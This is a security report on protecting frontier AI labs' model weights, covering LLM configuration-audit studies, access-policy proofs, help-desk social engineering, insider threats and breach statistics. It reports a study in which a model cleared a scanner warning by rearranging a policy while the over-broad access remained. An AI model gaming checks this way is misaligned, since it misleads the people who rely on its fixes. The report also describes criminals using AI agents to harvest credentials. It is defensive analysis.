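Most published tests of AI on written configuration use old models. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a sample of 430 real configuration scripts from GitHub. When asked in general terms to look for security problems, the models found 42% and 51% of the weaknesses. With step-by-step instructions, both found at least 67%.

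The instructions did not help with every weakness. In a separate test on short snippets, GPT-4o found 10 of 16 cases in which a script for Ansible, a configuration tool, gave administrator rights by default, but only seven when given the detailed instructions. Current models would probably do much better on both tests, but even a perfect reading of the files would miss the 2 a.m. change because the files don't contain it.

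A repair can also clear a scanner's warning without fixing the problem. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three older models on fixing problems that a scanner had flagged in Terraform files. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removed the warning in 83.3% of 96 repairs. The researchers could compare the planned cloud systems before and after the repair for only 14 of the real-world files, and the underlying problem remained in 10 of these. In a typical case, the model rearranged a policy so that the scanner's check no longer applied, but the policy still granted access to every resource. The prompt included the scanner's warning but did not explain what the rule was meant to protect. The sample is small, but a lab should check what a repaired policy allows, as well as whether the warning has gone.

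Agents that can query the live cloud have stronger results. *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) tested one on 9,967 findings that two commercial scanners had rated high in eight production environments. A scanner gives the same rating wherever a rule fires, but the agent checked what was connected to each flagged item, whether anything was running there, and whether the internet could reach it. It lowered 58.5% of the ratings and raised 16.6%.

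In 49% of the cases that the researchers traced, the deciding fact was outside the flagged item, such as in a neighbouring system or another security product. The contractor's access is similarly invisible from the bucket's rules alone. Direct checks of the live systems confirmed the deciding fact in 99.4% of the cases they could settle, or 81.8% if every unchecked case counts as wrong. The agent only re-rated problems that a scanner had already found. Goldberg and Engelberg, who work for a security company, did not measure how many important facts the agent missed, and they could not show that attackers were more likely to exploit the findings it had raised.

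### Proving what a policy allows

Automated reasoning can give a firmer answer than a language model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a system called Zelkova that translates access policies into logical formulas. It passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check whether outsiders can read a bucket, Zelkova in effect asks whether any request *x* satisfies

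Outsider(*x*) ∧ Allowed(*x*)

where ∧ means "and". If the solver finds such a request, the lab has an example of unwanted access. If the solver shows that none exists, the result is a proof that covers every possible request, which no amount of testing could achieve. Amazon relies on this heavily: one of its solvers handles about a billion calls a day across several products, according to University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

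Several kinds of policy apply to the same request, so analysing one policy is not enough. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues at AWS built a tool that proves properties of the policies in combination. AWS (2025) announced in June that its Access Analyzer could list every user and role inside a company that has access to chosen storage and databases. It repeats the analysis daily. The lab can also block bad policies before they take effect. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes a check that rejects any new policy granting a permission the lab has forbidden.

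AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes the tool's limits. The analysis of outside access can take up to 30 minutes after a policy change, and some company-wide changes aren't analyzed until the next scan, which can be up to 24 hours later. When the analyzer can't determine whether an outsider has access, it reports a possible problem, which causes some false alarms but fewer misses. The analysis of inside access doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

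These proofs cover AWS policies, but a lab also has permissions on GitHub, in chat and often in other clouds. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to Azure's access rules compared with AWS's.

A proof also covers only the property that someone chose to check, and even "public" needs a definition. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of Zelkova's tests for a public policy is whether it admits more than a set number of internet addresses. That test may therefore miss a policy that admits a single stranger. In the contractor's case, the analyzer would correctly list the evaluation role among those that can read the weights, and a reviewer would approve it. The reviewer would also have to ask who can run a job under that role.

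### Comparing intended with actual access

The lab should therefore begin by writing down who ought to have access to its most valuable data. One rule might be that only the training and evaluation roles may read the weights, and that only research staff may run jobs under those roles. Checking permissions against that rule would have revealed the contractor's access. Such rules are often unwritten, because each team leader knows only some of them and the reasons for them are in old messages. An AI model can draft them from job descriptions, design notes and past requests for access. It should not base the draft on current permissions, because the rules would then allow access that was granted by mistake. The person responsible for the data has to approve the rules.

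Next, the lab computes actual access from the live systems, following every role that a person can use, and compares the result with the intended list. Suppose it intends 12 people to be able to read the weights, and finds that 31 can, including 11 of the 12. Twenty people have access they should not have, and one lacks access she needs. Her missing access is a risk too, because people who can't do their work during an outage tend to grant themselves broad permissions by hand.

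Some permissions on the approved list go unused. Access Analyzer can report roles and permissions idle for a set number of days. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends regularly using such records to remove permissions, but warns that a policy generated from recent activity may be too strict. For example, a role that restores backups once a year will look idle for most of the year. The lab can reduce disruption by telling owners before it removes a permission and by making removed permissions quick to restore.

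The search for exposed secrets should cover the places Wiz searched, including old file versions and employees' public projects. The lab has to cancel any working key it finds. Microsoft recommends that sharing links last an hour or less and give access to as few files as possible. Wiz advises keeping public material in a separate storage account, so that a link with too much access opens nothing private. Regular scans from outside the network can find open databases like DeepSeek's.

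The lab has to repeat all this whenever permissions change and run a full comparison every day. Emergency permissions should expire automatically. If the engineer's 2 a.m. change had expired after eight hours, the training run could have continued while someone wrote a narrower rule, and the access would have closed even if everyone forgot about it. To find out what its checks miss, the lab can deliberately expose a test bucket of worthless files and measure how long the security team takes to notice.

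A growing list of exceptions is the clearest sign that such a programme is failing, especially if the exceptions have no owner or end date. The number of open findings can be misleading. On AWS, archiving a finding takes it off the active list, just as removing the access does, but leaves the access in place. The lab should therefore track how many people can read the weights and check a sample of dismissed findings, since Microsoft's link had been flagged and then dismissed. If a permission keeps coming back after someone removes it, a team probably needs it or an automated tool is restoring it. Reports from outsiders are another warning, because each one describes a problem that the lab's own checks should have found first.

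## Help desks, stolen credentials and insiders

A correct list of permissions protects the weights only if the people using those permissions are who they seem to be and mean no harm. An outsider can persuade someone to reset an employee's login, or steal a password or a logged-in session. An employee or contractor can also misuse access the lab deliberately gave them. These methods rarely need a flaw in the lab's code, so a code audit does little to stop them. But the lab runs its own logins, help desk and approvals, so it can make all three methods much harder without a code audit.

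### How a phone call defeats a strong login

Suppose a lab requires a password and a physical security key for every login. Sooner or later a researcher loses her key, and the help desk has to let her back in. If it does so for anyone who knows her employee number and her manager's name, an attacker needs only those two facts to get in. An account is only as secure as the easiest way into it, which is often the recovery process, because that process exists for people who can't prove their identity in the usual way.

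Voice phishing means tricking someone by telephone into giving up a login or resetting one. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that it was more common than email phishing in the intrusions Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025. Attackers often target help desks because a single reset can get them past multi-factor authentication.

The best-documented example is Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. Business Today (2025) reports Clorox's claim that the attacker called twice, posing as the same employee. On the second call he mentioned trouble with remote access, and the help desk reset the employee's Okta password. The National CIO Review's *Security Breached by Complacency* describes transcripts in the court filings in which callers said openly that they couldn't log in. Agents then reset both passwords and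 multi-factor logins without further checks, and didn't tell the employees concerned. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Cognizant was recorded giving away the access.

Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, including $49 million for recovery work. It also claims that the help desk repeatedly ignored a clear policy on resets, The Record reports. Cognizant told the media that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it didn't manage Clorox's cybersecurity, according to SecurityWeek. Whoever is right about the contract, a written policy did not stop the resets, and the agents' software evidently let them reset a login without completing the checks.

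Attackers used similar methods against British retailers in April 2025. The chairman of Marks & Spencer told members of Parliament that the attackers got in through impersonation involving a third party. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated that the attack cost it £300 million in operating profit. Co-op, a grocery chain, also traced its intrusion to someone who posed as an employee to get an account reset. The attackers stole personal data on all 6.5 million members, and Co-op lost about £206 million in sales.

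Other callers go straight to the employee. In 2025 a criminal group phoned staff at companies that use Salesforce, pretended to be from IT support, and talked them through connecting an application to the company's Salesforce account. The application then copied the customer records. Salesforce's software worked as designed. Google warned about this campaign in June, and in August it disclosed that the group had copied business contacts from one of Google's own Salesforce accounts. If a company with Google's security staff can lose data this way, training alone is unlikely to protect a lab.

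AI also helps the attackers who call help desks. Google Cloud reports that by late 2025 attackers were using it to research their targets and carry out social engineering more productively. Cloned voices and faces also make it risky for a help desk to accept a familiar voice or a face on a screen as proof of identity. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake.

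### Stolen passwords and sessions

Attackers can also use a login that somebody has already stolen, without talking to anyone. Malware on a home computer may copy saved passwords and session cookies, the strings that keep a browser logged in after the user has passed every check. Attackers can also gain access with keys that developers leave in public places.

Thieves often sell this access. In 2022, the median time between a first break-in and the arrival of a second criminal group was more than eight hours. Kutscher reports that by 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A security team that leaves a minor malware alert until morning may by then face a different, more capable intruder.

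AI agents have also made credential theft faster. On 8 September 2026 Google reported that a group, probably after money, had broken into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter. The intruders gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and written playbooks, and its agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without a human operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

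The AI agents used familiar techniques to compromise third parties' credentials (CyberInsider, 2026). They scanned for vulnerabilities, so better-patched software would probably have protected some of the victims. John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, warns in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that criminals will move towards "attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

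Attackers can easily automate checking stolen credentials. Google found an attacker's dashboard that could sort and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including logins for cloud and AI services. In April, an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to rent powerful accelerators at the victim's expense. In one quarter, Mandiant investigated several extortion cases in which thieves took proprietary models, source code or prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies.

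In September Google said it had not seen an attack on a real target that was fully autonomous from first scan to break-in. That may already be out of date, since in November Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) under the heading "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it is so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A few members of a private online forum were using it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, when the group was still using the model regularly.

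One member worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). To find the model, the members guessed its web address from how Anthropic had named other models' addresses, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that they knew the naming pattern from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor, the training-data contractor caught up in the first LiteLLM attack, in March. So a theft from one supplier apparently helped outsiders use access they had gained through another.

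Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights. But the group was able to use a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public for safety reasons.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* notes that the group did not exploit a traditional software vulnerability. That doesn't quite settle whether an audit could have helped. A secret address should never be enough to open a model. When a request arrives, the server should check whether that account may use that particular model. If Anthropic's code lacked this check, an auditing agent might have noticed. If somebody had given the contractor's accounts permission to use every model, the mistake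 was in the settings. The published accounts don't say which it was.

In either case the lab can give each contractor a named account that works only from a managed device, reaches only the models in that person's current task and expires when the task ends. It can also watch for use that doesn't fit the task. Two weeks of regular use by forum members should look different from a contractor's evaluation work, though the difference may be small if the contractor's job is to try out new models.

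### People with legitimate access

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

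A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge saw no sign at the trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

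The value of the loss is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The case is more informative about detection. Two thousand pages in about a year is roughly six a day, which an alarm for large transfers would probably miss. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop and turned it into PDF files before uploading it. Google found those uploads only after he had resigned. It learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive, and it then searched his past network activity.

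In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock at around the same time. Researchers often move between labs and take much of what they know with them, including training techniques, and blocking uploads can't prevent this.

Some insiders are hired under false or stolen identities. North Korea places IT workers at foreign companies this way, mainly to earn money for the state. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

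KnowBe4, a company that trains people to resist phishing, hired one of these workers in 2024 after video interviews and a background check. It caught him quickly because his new laptop began to load malware almost immediately. Most are more patient, and in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, they went undetected for a median of 122 days, according to Kutscher. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so if they discover a worker on day 122, they have already lost the records of the worker's first 32 days. The lab should therefore keep access logs for at least a year.

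A lab can make this kind of fraud much harder by requiring every new employee to collect a laptop and security key in person and show an identity document. It can also look for remote-control software and for several employees' laptops sharing one home connection. These checks would not have stopped Ding, who was a genuine employee.

### What hardware keys can and cannot stop

Many companies still use login codes sent by text message or generated by an app. An attacker can build a fake login page, wait for an employee to type in the password and code, and pass both to the real site within seconds. A hardware key prevents this. It holds a private key that never leaves the device, and at each login it signs a message that includes the address of the website the browser is visiting. The real site rejects a signature made for the fake one, even if the employee suspects nothing.

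In the summer of 2022, a group of attackers texted employees of Cloudflare and the communications company Twilio links to fake login pages. Twilio employees gave up their logins, and the attackers reached the data of more than 200 Twilio customers. Three Cloudflare employees also typed their passwords into the fake page, but the company required hardware keys, so the attackers couldn't log in. This is close to a natural experiment, since the attackers used the same trick at about the same time and people fell for it at both companies.

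Evidence since then supports using hardware keys but also shows that attackers can get around them. Google had required its staff to use the keys for years when it lost the Salesforce data. A caller who persuades an employee to approve an application doesn't need to log in as that employee. Kutscher describes attackers collecting session cookies and long-lived access tokens, which work after login. A key also doesn't protect an account if the help desk will register a new one for a stranger, or if the login page still offers a code by text message to anyone who clicks "try another way".

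### Recovery, sessions and approvals

The lab should therefore begin by removing every weaker login option for staff and contractors. Each person gets two hardware keys and keeps one at home or in a safe. Someone who loses the first can use the second to register a replacement, so most emergencies no longer go through the help desk.

A person who has lost both hardware keys needs a recovery procedure about as strong as the login. The simplest is to visit an office with an identity document. For someone who can't travel, the help desk ends the call and dials the number in the personnel records. An attacker may have taken over that number or changed the record, so the help desk shouldn't use any number changed in the past month. The employee's manager then confirms the request with their own hardware key. The system notifies the employee through every known channel and waits, perhaps until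 the next day, before it restores sensitive access. A researcher who loses both keys at a conference will lose a day's work. The lab should accept that delay in advance, because attackers could exploit an exception for urgent cases by pretending to be in a hurry.

The software has to enforce these steps. If a help-desk agent can reset a login alone, a caller needs to persuade only one person. The agent's screen should not offer the reset button until the manager's approval has arrived. A small, separate team should handle resets for administrators and anyone who can reach the weights. The same rules apply to a chatbot that can reset logins. An AI code audit can check whether the recovery software enforces the steps.

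Short sessions limit how long a stolen cookie works, but a stolen 12-hour session still lasts another six hours on average. That was enough time for the credential-stealing agents in the case Google described, so the lab shouldn't rely on expiry alone. It can tie each session to a secret stored in the laptop's hardware, so that a copied cookie fails on another machine. It can also require a fresh touch of the hardware key before anyone exports data, registers a device or connects an application. If people see this request too often, they will approve it without reading it, so the lab should save it for important actions. Only administrators should be able to approve new applications for company accounts.

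One person's login should never be enough to copy or move model weights. With two-person approval, an engineer submits a request, and a second person who knows the project approves it before the system releases a single-use key. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was extending this kind of control over its weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Speed limits work well for weights because the files are large, but they do little to protect a page of research notes. At one megabit per second, copying one terabyte would take about three months.

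The two approvals must be independent. When LiteLLM was hijacked for the second time, in October 2026, the attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Requiring each approver to touch a hardware key would make this harder for a remote intruder, and choosing the second approver at random from a qualified group would make it harder for two insiders to plan together. More often, the check fails because approvers stop reading the requests. A lab can measure this by occasionally sending a fake request that should be refused. Approval also slows research, so the training system should load weights automatically under its own restricted role, and people should need approval only to handle the files directly.

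### Monitoring and its costs to staff

Monitoring has to catch what these controls let through. The most useful records show who opened which weights, code or research documents, from which device, and where the data went next. An AI model can compare these records with a person's current project and flag, for example, a chip engineer who has been reading unrelated training notes for weeks. It might also connect small uploads spread over a year, as Google needed to do in Ding's case.

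False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting insiders, because nearly all staff are honest. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, two of whom are stealing secrets, and its monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each month. Each month, it will flag about 30 innocent people and at most two guilty ones. An alert should therefore lead to a quiet check of the records before anyone confronts the employee.

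Monitoring staff can do them serious harm. Investigators may come to suspect people because of their nationality, and a lab that depends on researchers from many countries would lose some of them. Constant surveillance can also discourage employees from raising safety concerns or talking to a lawyer or regulator. The lab can reduce the harm by telling staff what it records, excluding private messages and personal devices, requiring two people to agree before anyone reads an individual's full history, and having a body outside the security team review the cases. If most alerts concern one group of employees, or if investigators rarely clear anyone, the programme has gone wrong. Limiting people's access to what they need is usually better than watching them, because the limits apply to everyone without casting suspicion on anyone.

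### Testing a help desk

A written recovery procedure doesn't prove that help desk staff follow it on the phone, so the lab should have people call and try to get a login reset. Before the test, senior managers and any outside contractor agree to it in writing, and the employees whose names the callers will use give their consent. The callers know only what an outsider could find out, and they vary the story, the time of day and the urgency. Every account they ask about has a hidden marker that blocks a real reset, so a successful call does no harm. Some callers should be real employees with real problems, because otherwise a help desk that refuses everyone would get a perfect score.

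Testers should record where each call stopped, whether the help desk agent reported it, whether the employee got a warning and how soon the security team knew. If a caller succeeds, either the procedure is too weak or the software let the agent skip a step. Punishing the agent fixes neither problem and makes other agents less likely to report calls that worry them.

A test in which every fraudulent call fails is easy to overrate. If each call has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* test calls fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate still plausible after the test, roughly 3/*n*. The last column shows what that rate would mean if real attackers called 20 times.

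| Test calls, all refused | Highest plausible success rate per call | Chance that at least one of 20 real calls succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

The calculation assumes that the calls are independent and that the testers are as persuasive as real attackers, so the real risk may be higher. AI voice agents make 300 test calls affordable, but they also make repeated calls affordable for attackers, who can hang up and try another help desk worker. This is the best argument for software that won't let one worker reset a login alone. Testers can check that directly by asking a cooperative worker to try it. If the worker succeeds, the lab should fix the software before paying for more test calls.

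## What breach statistics say about how attackers get in

A lab choosing between testing its help desk, updating firmware and auditing more code needs to know how often attackers use each route. Two annual reports have the best public figures. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police forces. Kutscher covers the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

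In both reports, about a third of cases began with an exploited flaw. An audit of the victim's own code could have prevented only a small part of that third, because most exploited flaws are in products the victim got from someone else.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
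| Phishing by email (Verizon includes text messages) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Voice phishing (Verizon includes other live deception) | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Insiders | Left out | 6% | 14% |
| Break-in at another company | Counted separately | 5% | 17% |
| Everything else | About 34% | 31% | 9% |

The last column covers intrusions into cloud systems, where a lab keeps much of what it values. In these intrusions, attackers began with voice phishing almost four times as often as with an exploited flaw.

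### What the percentages count

Verizon's 31% for exploited flaws is a share of about 20,000 breaches, excluding those caused by employees' mistakes, such as leaving a database open, and by insiders misusing their access. Exploited flaws account for about 27% of all the breaches Verizon counted. A lab that compares code auditing with checks on cloud settings or staff should use the lower figure, because the higher one excludes the breaches those checks are meant to prevent.

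The four first steps that Verizon names add up to 66% of the 20,000 breaches. Verizon says it leaves unknown values out of its samples, but this sample includes nearly all the breaches not caused by mistakes or insiders. Investigators are unlikely to have found the first step in almost every one, so the other 34% probably includes many breaches where nobody knows how the attacker got in.

Verizon also records the first action it can determine, which may not be the first one the attacker took. Suppose an attacker logs in with a bought password and then exploits a flaw on an internal server. If only the exploit leaves traces, Verizon will count it as the first step.

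Mandiant's percentages cover only cases in which investigators identified the first step, and they add up to 100% because each case has one first step. "Everything else" in the table combines access that another criminal group had already gained (10%), infected or fake websites (8%) and a mix of other methods (13%). "Stolen credentials" typically means the earliest evidence was an attacker logging in with a valid password, so investigators may not know how the attacker got it.

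Attackers used credentials as the first step in 13% of the breaches Verizon analyzed, but at some point in 39%, because intruders often steal passwords once they are inside. They exploited flaws as the first step in 31% and at some point in 32%. Attackers evidently use flaws mostly to get in, and afterwards rely more on logins and ordinary administrators' tools.

Verizon found third parties involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. It counts a breach as involving a third party if the attacker exploited a flaw in a supplier's product, stole data the supplier was holding, or came in through a supplier's connection to the victim. The figure therefore includes breaches in which nobody broke into a supplier, such as when an attacker exploits a flaw in a Microsoft server that the victim forgot to update. If the 48% includes nearly all breaches that involved an exploited flaw, only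 about 20–25% of all breaches involved a supplier's own systems or connections.

One breach can therefore appear in several of Verizon's percentages, so the 31%, 39% and 48% can't meaningfully be added together. If an attacker talks a help desk into resetting a password, logs in and copies customer records from an outside database company, the breach counts as live deception, credential abuse and third-party involvement. Mandiant's table of first steps would list it only as voice phishing.

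Changes in the categories also affect comparisons between years. The share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, but Verizon had begun to count live deception separately. Under the old categories, the share would have been 16%.

The two reports also draw on different victims. Companies hire Mandiant to investigate intrusions they consider serious. Verizon collects data from many kinds of contributors, and this year it gathered more in bulk from public extortion campaigns and ransomware groups. The share attributed to exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% in the same year. Part of that rise may come from the new data, so the rise is weak evidence that attackers have changed their methods. Verizon warns that ransomware groups sometimes invent victims or recycle old ones.

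Within each report, the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw depends heavily on which victims are counted. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives 20% for healthcare, 22% for finance and 38% for manufacturing. Mandiant's figure is 28% in the Americas and 51% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Computer Weekly reports that Verizon acknowledges a skew towards North America. Verizon's margin of error of 0.9 percentage points covers only chance variation, which matters far less than the choice of victims. The close match between the two reports' overall figures, 31% and 32%, may be partly a coincidence.

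### What an audit of the victim's own code could have prevented

Let *E* be the share of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw, and *s* the share of those flaws that are in code the victim wrote. If every victim had audited its own code perfectly and fixed everything in time, the share of breaches prevented would have been

*E* × *s*

With *E* at 31%, an own-code share (*s*) of 5% gives about 1.6% of breaches, and a share of 20% gives about 6%. Both shares are illustrative assumptions. If the audits had caught only half the flaws in time, the results would be 0.8% and 3%.

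Verizon says that most of the exploited flaws it counts are in suppliers' products, so *s* is below half. Even perfect audits of victims' own code would therefore have prevented less than about 16% of breaches, and probably much less. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators met most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP and Oracle and in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents. Thousands of companies run such products, so attackers can use one exploit many times, while a flaw in a company's private code usually works against only that company.

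Mandiant's definition of an exploit covers only flaws with a CVE number, the identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. A mistake in a company's private web service usually doesn't get one, so an audit of the victim's own code could have found very few of the flaws behind Mandiant's 32%. Attacks on private code probably fall mostly into the mixed group of 13%, which includes SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into a web form. But they can account for only part of that group, because it also includes password guessing, poisoned software updates and several other methods.

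For comparison, malware from a single extortion campaign against users of Oracle's E-Business Suite turned up in 3.2% of Mandiant's investigations. If an audit at Oracle had found the exploited flaw first, it might have prevented about as many intrusions as perfect audits by the victims in all of Mandiant's investigations would have with *s* at 10%.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of an audit. Finding passwords and keys left in code would prevent some of the breaches Verizon counts under credentials. An audit can also find weaknesses that matter later in an attack. For example, statistics on how attackers first get in would count the July intrusion at OpenAI as a flaw in a supplier's software and leave out the weakness in OpenAI's own sign-on.

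### Zero-days and known flaws

The remedy for an exploited flaw depends on whether a fix exists at the time of the attack. If the flaw is a zero-day, meaning no fix exists yet, only finding it earlier or isolating the software protects the victim. For a known flaw, the victim could have installed the fix.

Companies are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon combined scans of more than 13,000 organisations and looked for flaws that CISA lists as used in confirmed attacks.

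| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that an organisation had fixed everywhere | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws that it had not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to fix a flaw everywhere | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws in the median organisation | 11 | 16 |

In 2025, organisations had fixed the remaining 58% of listed flaws on some machines but not others. The 43 days run from when a scanner detected the flaw until the organisation fixed the last copy. Organisations fixed most copies sooner, with 60–70% still vulnerable after one week and 35% after four weeks. Verizon expects about 9% to stay vulnerable for the foreseeable future.

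The median is about twice what RAND's SL2 benchmark allows, and attackers sometimes need only hours.

The share fixed within a week has barely changed in several years, although companies have bought better tools and come under more pressure from regulators. Verizon suggests that organisations may be near the limit of what they can patch with their present resources. Their workload has grown. In one Verizon dataset, scanners found 527 million vulnerable copies in 2025, up from 69 million in 2022, across about the same number of organisations. AI could help test updates and decide which to install first, but AI audits will also produce many more fixes to install.

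Old flaws remain useful to attackers. Verizon examined 991 publicly catalogued flaws with detectable attacks in the past year. Attackers tried nearly half of them almost every day, and about 80% of that group were catalogued before 2024. Many of these attempts were automated, and the figures don't show how often they succeeded. Sales of stolen access are better evidence of success. Most offers of access gained through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two well-known attacks on Microsoft's email server, appeared two to three years after the flaws became public.

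But the flaws Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 began as zero-days. Kutscher reports that at least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and that six more used it afterwards. At least two groups attacked SharePoint before Microsoft's patches of 20 and 21 July, and three others followed. In the Oracle campaign, attackers first succeeded in August, probably before a fix existed, and sent the extortion emails in September.

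Nine of the 15 groups that Mandiant tracked exploiting the SAP and SharePoint flaws therefore started after a patch was available. This figure counts groups, not victims, and the early groups may have done more damage. Still, a company that patched within hours would have escaped many of the later attackers, even though both flaws began as zero-days.

Other repairs in Verizon's report took longer. Companies with mature development processes took six to seven months to fix half the flaws in their own code in three common categories, including memory errors. For mistakes in checking input, they took more than 13 months. OpenAI says it fixed serious findings in its own code within hours, so a lab that acts on its audits can be much faster. Fixing half the weak passwords and excess permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months, and a software patch would not have corrected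 those settings.

### If suppliers audited their code too

Suppliers now have access to the same models. If they all audited their products, the possible benefit would be much larger, because most of the exploited flaws are in those products. But finding a flaw early turns a possible zero-day into a known flaw, and customers stay exposed until they install the fix.

Let *u* be the share of customers who install a supplier's fix before attackers use the flaw. With perfect audits everywhere, the share of breaches prevented is

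*E* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *u*)

Verizon's patching figures give rough values for *u*. About 35% of vulnerable copies were fixed after a week and 65% after four weeks. The table shows the results, again as an illustration.

| Who audits, and how soon attackers use the flaw | If 5% of exploited flaws are in the victim's own code | If 20% are |
|---|---|---|
| Victims audit only their own code | 1.6% | 6.2% |
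| Suppliers audit too, and attackers need one week after the fix | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Suppliers audit too, and attackers need four weeks | 20.7% | 22.3% |
| Suppliers audit too, and every customer installs the fix in time | 31% | 31% |

The middle rows are probably optimistic. Verizon's figures describe flaws that attackers are already known to use, and companies are likely to be slower to install fixes that seem less urgent. An attacker with a 2026 model can also do a lot in a week. But customers don't have to install fixes when the supplier runs the software itself.

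The assumption about the victim's own code has a large effect in the first row but matters little once suppliers audit too. The result then depends mostly on the speed of patching. By installing fixes within hours, a lab can get nearly the full benefit when a supplier audits its products, though it cannot make every supplier do so.

All these figures also treat a blocked breach as one that never happens, though some attackers would try another route.

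### How far the figures apply to a frontier lab

Few of the victims resemble a frontier lab. Verizon knows the victim's size in about a third of its breaches, and 94% of those victims had 1,000 or fewer employees. Ransomware was involved in 48% of all breaches. Criminals who want a ransom can attack almost any company, so they tend to choose easy targets and widely used products. Someone who wants a particular lab's weights has to attack that lab, and so has more reason to study its private code. The share of breaches that involve flaws in the victim's own code could therefore be higher for labs than for other victims.

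Verizon stresses that its data include only attacks that succeeded and that someone noticed and reported, so breach statistics also don't measure the chance of being attacked. If a control stops nearly all attacks on one route, that route will look unimportant in the statistics, and a lab would be wrong to drop the control on that basis.

Theft by states is probably undercounted. Among breaches where the type of outside attacker was identified, Verizon links close to 15% to states. A ransomware group has to tell its victims that it has broken in, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion that way. But a spy who copies a model has good reason to hide the theft. The median espionage case that Mandiant investigated had gone undetected for 122 days, and that figure excludes intrusions that were never discovered.

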